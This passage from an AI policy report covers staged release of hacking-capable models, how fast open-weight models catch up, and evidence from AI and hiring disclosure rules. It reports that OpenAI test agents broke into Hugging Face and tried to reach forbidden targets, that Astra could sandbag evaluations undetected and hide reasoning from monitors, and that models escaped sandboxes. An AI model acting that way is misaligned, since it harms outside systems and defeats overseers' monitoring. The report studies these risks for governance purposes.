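Over eight weeks, the ledger gained only 15 repairs while the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck concludes from the ledger that repairs have stalled. It had pointed out the mismatch between the two records in September, and it notes that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in bulk, which may explain some of the difference. Anyone who quotes either record's total as the result of Project Glasswing should say which record it comes from. Both records support the weaker conclusion that discovery is far ahead of repair.

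Some of the reports may not need a fix. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of findings are real, but this rate is based on findings that its partner security firms have reviewed (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings themselves. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so the share of real vulnerabilities among the reports a volunteer receives could be much lower.

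Project Glasswing therefore has a small transfer problem of its own. A company such as Mozilla can assign engineers to fix its own code, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws. When Anthropic took the same method to volunteer projects, the volunteers lacked time to read the reports and make repairs, much as California had lacked teachers for its smaller classes. Business customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their fixing their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, so rapid repair does not always require a restricted model.

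It is harder to say whether the programme has prevented any attacks. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and has found evidence that attackers used two of them. VulnCheck reads this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But early repair could also have made the flaws useless to attackers, or attackers could have used more of them without anyone noticing. The same three explanations fit the GPT-2 record. The count also covers only flaws that Anthropic reported, so it misses attacks on flaws that somebody else found with a similar model.

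The restriction on access to Mythos failed almost immediately. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them was an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices and still had access about two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

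The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Still, this single case is enough to show that vetting the organisations that receive a model does not ensure that only they can access it. The finding should apply to other developers that work with contractors. A law requiring restricted access would have the same weakness unless it also set standards for the developer's suppliers.

### OpenAI's wider access

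OpenAI withheld less. It put GPT-5.5 on general release about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, relying on refusals and filters to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of 7 May:

- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. If they ask for a working exploit of a published flaw, it refuses.
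- Verified defenders get a version that will write that exploit for a test on systems they are authorised to use. It still refuses to attack a live target.
- A small group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also carry out such an attack when the work is authorised.

Users at the highest level face stricter identity checks, and from June they also needed phishing-resistant login protection. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The public therefore already had most of the capability, behind safeguards, and the programme restricted who could use it with fewer refusals.

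Outside tests suggest that GPT-5.5's hacking ability was close to Mythos Preview's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs.

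These assessments are valuable because neither developer wrote them, but they measure what the models can do and do not show whether restricting access prevented any attacks. OpenAI's announcement includes endorsements from companies such as Cisco and Intel, and OpenAI promises a technical account later. The announcement does not include the number of flaws found or fixed, so readers cannot tell from it whether wider access led to more repairs than Anthropic's narrower programme.

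In September, OpenAI used both general release and restricted access for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", its highest level for hacking ability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. In one expert-led test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

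OpenAI chose to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, rather than being forced to by regulation. It released the public version on 3 September but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported. OpenAI set no date for giving more defenders access to those functions.

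Keeping Astra's dangerous functions from everyone else depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 83 percent (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches accounts for abuse, so the actual risk should be lower. A high refusal rate still cannot replace the filters and account monitoring, because attackers can try repeatedly.

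### How long a head start lasts

The length of the head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders depends on who else could supply its capability. The unauthorised group had the model itself on the first day. After about two weeks, a competitor had released a nearly equal model to the public, with safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* notes that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on most of the exploit benchmarks that Anthropic cited.

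Open-weight models matter most for the replication lag, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The best current estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI ran two kinds of test on leading open-weight models, looked for closed models with similar results, and counted the months between their releases.

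AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

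AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a small set of them. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Once attackers can download a model with the same capability, the lower cost may let them use it far more often than the defenders who had it first.

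If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against such projections because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, which open-weight developers may need longer to match. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, was ahead of GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Kimi K3 was due for release at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, so this shortfall does not show that the lag has grown beyond seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

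Open-source maintainers repair flaws so slowly that even the longest of these estimates looks short. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, or just under four a day. That left 4,458 disclosed flaws without a recorded patch, which maintainers would need more than three years to deal with at the same pace. Many of these reports are duplicates, false alarms or trivial, and some repairs go unrecorded. Even if only a quarter needed a patch, the work would take nearly ten months, and users would then have to install the patches.

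At this rate, another month of restricted access gives open-source maintainers time for about 115 more patches. More maintainers or better reports could allow as many extra patches within the existing head start. Anthropic also described maintainers as severely short of capacity, and estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A legislature that required a fixed waiting period before release without addressing capacity could therefore achieve much less than it expected.

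### What changed between 2019 and 2026

The two periods differ on most of the conditions that determine whether staging can help.

| Condition | GPT-2 in 2019 | Restricted models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication lag | Less than nine months, by students | About two weeks for a competitor's model with safeguards; four to seven months for open-weight models after ordinary advances |
| Visibility of misuse | OpenAI watched public forums | Developers can monitor use on their own servers, but not use of a competitor's or open-weight model |
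| Defenders' use of the interval | Four partners studied detection, bias and misuse | About 200 Glasswing organisations could search for flaws; repair is the bottleneck |
| Developer's control | OpenAI could delay the next size but not recall the last | Developers can change safeguards or withdraw access |

The time others need to produce a similar model has changed least. It was less than a year in both periods, so the GPT-2 case still supports the prediction that a head start will be short. Losing that head start is much more dangerous now, because a copy of Mythos Preview could find ways into a bank's computer systems, whereas GPT-2 could write passable text.

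Developers can see more of what their users do than OpenAI could in 2019, but less than the design of these programmes suggests. An unauthorised group, for example, used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the press reported it. Nor can anyone tell from an attack alone which model the attacker used. If attacks increased next year, Anthropic could search its own logs for a connection, but it could not find out whether the increase came from the use of an open-weight model. Monitoring in 2026 is therefore better evidence about misuse of a single product than about misuse of a capability across all models.

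Defenders in 2019 had little to repair, though they could build detectors and warn the public to be suspicious. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that people would learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more", but nobody measured whether they did. The 2026 programmes are much more informative as trials because defenders used their head start to patch software flaws, and patches can be counted. For the same reason, their results are less applicable to risks that defenders can't patch. For example, hospitals with early access to a model that can help design a pathogen could not fix the body's vulnerabilities the way developers fix software.

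Control over the model also determines which case a developer should learn from. OpenAI published GPT-2's parameters at each stage, so staging could only delay the next step. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are still in that position. They could copy OpenAI's sequence of sizes, but they would not have the filters, account checks and power of withdrawal that Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on. For them, GPT-2 is the better guide, even though its models are primitive. It shows that they can pause between sizes to study the results, and that others may release similar models while they wait. It provides little evidence that pausing would prevent misuse of a model as capable as today's.

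### Harm before release

In all these programmes, staging is meant to reduce harm caused by a model's users. No malicious user was behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It involved OpenAI agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models write exploits. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not learn about the attack until a week after it occurred.

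The unnamed model was not yet on the market, so customers had no access to it, but that did not protect Hugging Face. Staging the release by model size, function or user group could not have prevented the harm, which occurred before the first stage.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, GPT-5.6 Sol was more dangerous during OpenAI's own test than when customers used it. OpenAI has since built simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests.

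Holding a model back could even increase this risk, because a longer delay can mean more internal use: the developer continues to test the model and may use it to build the next one. The effect depends on how the developer uses the delay. After the July incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and added monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. This extends staged release to the company's own staff, who become the first group of users.

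Early results are encouraging but narrow. Astra did not try to reach the forbidden targets in the simulated ExploitGym tasks, but OpenAI designed those tasks after a known incident, and the next incident may happen differently. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors check for signs of misbehavior, is less informative than its predecessor's. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and it reports that Astra otherwise breaks fewer safety restrictions. Still, a clean test result is weaker evidence when a model can hide what it is doing.

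Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to break out of isolated environments in controlled tests. It is also better at finding flaws, so an escape could do more damage.

A government that wants to reduce this risk needs a rule that applies before release, because a law that regulated only the stages of public access would have applied too late for Hugging Face. California's requirement that large developers summarise catastrophic risks from internal use is one example, and the American proposal to collect notice of planned training runs would have been another.

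## Comparisons between companies and between jurisdictions

A rule that applies before release may lead a developer to withhold its model from the country that made the rule. One developer's account cannot show how often this happens. But developers offer most models in several countries, so researchers can compare how a company handled the same model under different laws.

### The same model in three markets

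*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of the others had practical causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support.

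Eleven percent of the 375 releases is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, which together come close to 68. The 68 cases therefore seem to count a model twice if it arrived late in both places, and they may reflect far fewer than 68 separate decisions.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle. It restricts what companies may do with information about identifiable people, including training models on it. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more obstacles than models that handle only text.

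A law's effects can be hard to predict from its text. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, because the UK adopted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before it left. Yet companies held back about 15 more releases in the EU than in the UK. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

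A comparison of only two jurisdictions cannot separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of slow clarification of the rules, or either from other differences, such as the number of languages a product must support. A developer may also plan a single launch for all of Europe. Trouble with EU regulators would then delay British users too, and the measured gap would understate the real difference between the two regimes.

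GovAI may have wrongly attributed some delays to regulation, because it inferred the causes from public sources. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that would have happened anyway. But even if GovAI were wrong about a quarter of the 56 cases it attributed to regulation, regulation would still be the main cause in 42 of the 68 cases, or 62 percent.

The rates also differ widely between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rates of the four. This may be because Meta runs social networks and has more personal data it would like to train on. If Meta accounted for a fifth of all releases (an invented share), the other three companies would have delayed or withheld only about 7 percent of theirs in the EU. The 11 percent average would therefore be a poor basis for planning by a government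 that expects to deal mostly with those three.

Delays in releasing models in the EU and the UK became rarer over time, so an average over eight years is a poor basis for planning. For the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached either market late. By then, companies had built up compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators had answered some of the legal questions.

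GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to Europeans' access to the strongest models than European regulation. It notes that several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, went only to selected organisations in 2026, and that American export controls led Anthropic to pull Mythos and the previously widely available Fable.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI saw no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, which is the finding that matters most for compute reporting. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable, so companies had not had to consider the risk of a fine under the Act when deciding whether to launch in Europe. Experience with data protection suggests that companies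 might hesitate to launch there if the Commission enforces the Act strictly before explaining what it requires.

GovAI measured a change in conduct but did not try to measure harm. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study does not show whether a delay was worthwhile, because GovAI did not check whether the companies used the extra time to protect anyone's data.

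### A law that lets employers judge whether it applies

A company can also respond to a rule by deciding that the rule doesn't cover it. Such decisions affect the evidence about New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

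For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues counted how many employers had published audit reports and notices. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the 391 employers were chosen at random from a list of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students' searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Firms that hire fewer graduates may behave differently.

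The law may not have applied to some of the 95 percent of employers that appeared to ignore it, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gives a score, so the employer effectively decides whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The right-hand column of the table shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

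| Why the search found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
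| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. If 40 of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, 18 audits would mean that 45 percent of them had published one. If 300 did, the figure would be 6 percent. The data give no reason to prefer either number. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, much as some developers kept their models out of Europe.

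The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

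Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad audit results. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit would be evidence against the employer. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that employers hid bad results. But a city that judged the law by its published audits could conclude that hiring software had become fair when employers with unfair software had simply not published their audits.

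*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. It found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so these figures don't give a rate of non-compliance either. Many audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculate that tools that seem to pass the 0.8 test could often fail it once those applicants are counted. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record of earlier years.

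The best evidence about New York City's AI hiring law comes from an audit of its enforcement. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed what 32 companies had posted and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

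Both reviews covered the same companies under the same law, so the difference must come from how the reviewers worked or how strictly they read the rules. This is unusually direct evidence that a support factor (here, officials who can assess what firms send them) was missing. None of the 17 potential violations has been proved, but even if half were harmless, the department would have missed most of the real ones.

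The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but according to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints therefore did not show that applicants were content. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so it may well find more violations even if employers behave no worse.

Part of this experience should apply to compute reporting. A compute threshold leaves developers less discretion, because the number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how much weight a manager gives to a score. Other clauses, such as Europe's exemptions and the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53, leave developers more discretion. When a developer reports nothing under one of these clauses, outsiders face the same problem as the students in New York.

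Regulators of AI developers have one advantage over the city department. There are so few large developers that an official could ask each of them whether the law applies and why. The American proposal of 2024 would have done part of this by requiring firms that stopped large training runs to confirm that they had stopped. New York's employers did not have to explain in writing why they were exempt. If AI developers had to, failing to respond would be a violation.

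### Scoring companies on promises and disclosure

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test their models, share information about risks and protect model parameters from theft. The commitments included no system for checking compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

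Wright and colleagues had refused to treat an employer's silence as a violation, whereas Wang and colleagues score silence as zero. They defend this because the companies made their promises publicly, but they accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. The choice matters most for the protection of model parameters, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9 percent, but if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.) A company with excellent security would also score zero here if its policy was not to discuss it.

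Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they make no models that produce either. The promises were also so vague that the two people who independently scored each company disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 judgements before the group resolved the differences.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the rest 41 percent. Both gaps may indicate which companies keep their promises, but they are nearly the same comparison because all six forum members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that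 signing early mattered less than being a large frontier developer with the staff to publish documents.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies that signed in July 2023 already worked in ways that fit the commitments. Without scores from before then, nobody can tell whether signing changed anything. The commitments also fit some signatories poorly. Several hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model parameters meant little for them.

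An annual survey follows companies over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

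Changes in the measurement may explain part of the fall. Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, because six companies that had been scored before lost 15.5 points on average, ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for the French developer Mistral. New and possibly harder indicators could account for some of that loss, but some companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but it withheld the figure in 2025, even though its total score that year, 66, was among the best.

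Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with training data and the use and effects of released models. Voluntary disclosure of compute is rare and can stop at any time, which is a reason to require it by law. With so few voluntary disclosures, however, a government cannot use them to predict how accurately companies would report compute under such a law.

The index offers more help with the question of which features of a company matter:

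- Business model: the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate customers may ask for documentation that consumers never read.
- Openness: open-weight developers score higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Someone who predicted Alibaba's conduct from IBM's because both publish their parameters would be badly wrong.
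- Effort: companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six for which the researchers had to gather the information. The score therefore partly measures how much staff time a company was willing to spend.
- Reputation: the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

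Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice also scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. They may have signed because they were already more open.

The two sets of scores are evidence against the idea that some companies are simply more responsible than others, which would let a regulator use their record on one measure to predict their conduct on another. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but was in a middle group that averaged 36 on the transparency index. IBM scored 53 percent on the commitments and 95 on the index. The White House scores describe conduct up to a year earlier, and companies can change in that time. But two of the same researchers worked on both projects with similar methods, so it seems more likely that the companies did well on whatever suited their business.

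### Who volunteers for the Hiroshima reports

A third voluntary scheme is the reporting framework that the G7 countries launched in February 2025 under their Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first cycle by reading the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, interviewing participants and surveying 110 people who work on AI.

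Nine of the 24 organisations are Japanese, seven are American and none is Chinese. Eighteen have at least 250 employees and three have fewer than ten. The group includes telecommunications companies and consultancies as well as developers, so the total of 24 is a poor guide to how many frontier model developers took part.

The reports run from 9 to 60 pages and are hard to compare, since 13 describe a whole company's practices, ten mix these with details of particular models, and one concentrates on a model. Most don't clearly distinguish existing safeguards from planned ones. Companies wrote that they had red-teaming programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked. By the standard of the four outcomes, the scheme achieved some participation but produced little information outsiders could verify. Bogen and colleagues did find that writing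 a report could help an organisation notice gaps in its own procedures, a benefit that readers of the reports would not see.

In the Hiroshima reports, companies with more resources did not always give more detail. Some leading developers, which had the staff to answer at length, gave short answers and links to their own policy documents. Small developers were often specific about their testing but vague about who was in charge, and some used the report to advertise. On the Transparency Index, by contrast, companies that put in more effort scored higher. This may be because the index awards a point for a particular fact, such as the amount of compute in the final training run. Many of the Hiroshima questions are about whether an organisation does something, so a company can answer yes without giving details.

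The organisations that did not report are as informative as those that did. Seventeen organisations helped to develop the framework, so they must have known about it, but fewer than half submitted a report. If eight of the 17 reported and all eight had sound practices, the share of the 17 with sound practices could be anything from 47 percent (if none of the others did) to 100 percent (if all of them did). More reports from the same eight would not narrow that range.

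The survey is weaker evidence than the reports, because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details, and the proportion is probably lower among people who don't follow such channels. The publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon but states that this did not influence the findings. One author has since joined Amazon Web Services.

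### From willing firms to unwilling ones

Voluntary schemes are good evidence about what is possible. IBM disclosed six things in 2025 that no other company on the index did, and it still sells its models. A developer that calls such a disclosure impossible would have to explain how its position differs from IBM's. It might fairly point out that a company facing copyright lawsuits takes a bigger risk than IBM does when it lists the sources of its training data, but that risk would not make the disclosure impossible.

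Participation rates and disclosure quality may not transfer, because these companies chose whether to join and what to publish. Experience with the New York law suggests that reluctant companies may disclose far less when a law leaves the decision to them and the regulator rarely checks.

A European rule provides a more direct test. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, a subject on which the Transparency Index found little voluntary disclosure. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones as the Commission's enforcement powers began. If its list of missing summaries is complete and correct, providers had published about two-thirds of those required.

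xAI is the most interesting case. It had come last on the Transparency Index, jointly with Midjourney, and had not written a report for it. But it did publish a European summary for its model Grok. A legal duty can therefore get at least a document out of a company that discloses little of its own accord. The summary was thin: AIAL found no mention of removing child sexual abuse material, or of any other relevant measure, in the section on illegal content. Someone who predicted from xAI's voluntary record that it would ignore the law would have been wrong, and so would someone who expected the law to make it as open as IBM.

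Companies also treated similar duties differently from one model to the next. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had shown that it could write such a summary, so inability probably doesn't explain the gap. A regulator that checked one model and assumed the same for the company's others would have missed it.

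A government that wants to predict how a reluctant developer would respond to compute reporting can probably learn most from how that developer has responded to another binding duty. xAI's European summary is better evidence about xAI than OpenAI's record on voluntary commitments, because it shows what xAI did when a law required a specific document. This evidence would be stronger if the two duties carried similar penalties. The government would also need to reassess it after the first fine, because until then a company can only guess how much it will have to pay for a missing or empty document.

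## Disclosure and reporting rules in other industries

AI reporting rules are only a few years old, so people who defend them often cite evidence from industries that have had similar rules for decades. Kolt and colleagues point to healthcare, finance and aviation, and Ansari draws lessons from aviation and from the monitoring of financial transactions and drug side effects. This evidence supports an AI rule only if reporting helped in the other industry, and did so for reasons that also apply to AI developers.

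### Repeating a policy

Applying evidence about restaurants to AI developers is a much bigger step than repeating a programme in a similar place, and even repetition often gives a different result. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examines how well one study's results predict another's, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as deworming, bed nets and small loans.

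Collins reports in *Generalisability* that such predictions got the direction of the effect right 61 percent of the time for the typical combination of programme and outcome, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Predictions of the size of the effect typically missed by about 249 percent, so a predicted gain of four points would be off by about ten. Slides that Vivalt presented in 2019 give slightly better figures, 67 percent and 215 percent.

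Some programmes have far more predictable effects than others. In the 2019 results, researchers could predict the direction of the effect at least 90 percent of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For small loans and financial literacy training, they did only slightly better than chance on most outcomes.

In Vivalt's model, a programme has a true effect in each setting, and these effects vary around an average μ with a standard deviation τ. If they follow a bell curve, the chance that the effect in a new setting has the same sign as the average depends only on μ/τ. With an average effect of 0.1, that chance is 98 percent if the standard deviation is 0.05 and 69 percent if it is 0.2. Nobody can estimate τ for compute reporting, because that would take measured effects from several places and there are none.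 It is probably larger for a rule that works through the choices of firms and officials than for a bed net, which physically blocks mosquitoes.

Knowing more about each setting helps explain why results differ for some programmes but not others. The single most useful characteristic removed about two-thirds of the unexplained variance between settings in deworming's effect on children's weight, but even the most useful one removed none for the effect of unconditional cash payments on enrolment. Vivalt had only nine studies of deworming and weight, and chose the characteristic after seeing which fit best, so part of the deworming result may be luck.

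Who ran the programme did matter. In the 2019 figures, government programmes had effects roughly 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those run by charities or academics. That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But governments may work in harder places, which would make their programmes look less effective than they are.

The Kenyan school trial that Woolcock describes avoids this problem, because chance decided who ran the programme in each school. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, found that over 17 months, one extra teacher on a fixed-term contract raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations in the 64 schools where the charity, World Vision, managed the programme. That is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th. In the government's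 64 schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. (Woolcock's account has these schools doing worse than the controls, but the estimates fall on both sides of zero.)

The gap between the charity and the government depends on adjusting for pupils' scores before the trial. Without the adjustment, the estimates are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, a difference that could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures of 0.18 and 0.02 because the groups' scores differed at the start. That choice is reasonable, but relying on it makes the result less secure than most retellings suggest.

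Both organisations followed the instructions about equally well. Each filled the post in almost nine schools out of ten, and most teachers taught the right classes. But the government visited schools less often and paid teachers later, and pupils learned less where pay was late. Four months into the trial, the ministry also hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for everyone the government had hired. Bold and colleagues tentatively conclude that the government's teachers stopped believing their jobs depended on performance. The charity's teachers, who had the same contract, seem to have kept believing that theirs did.

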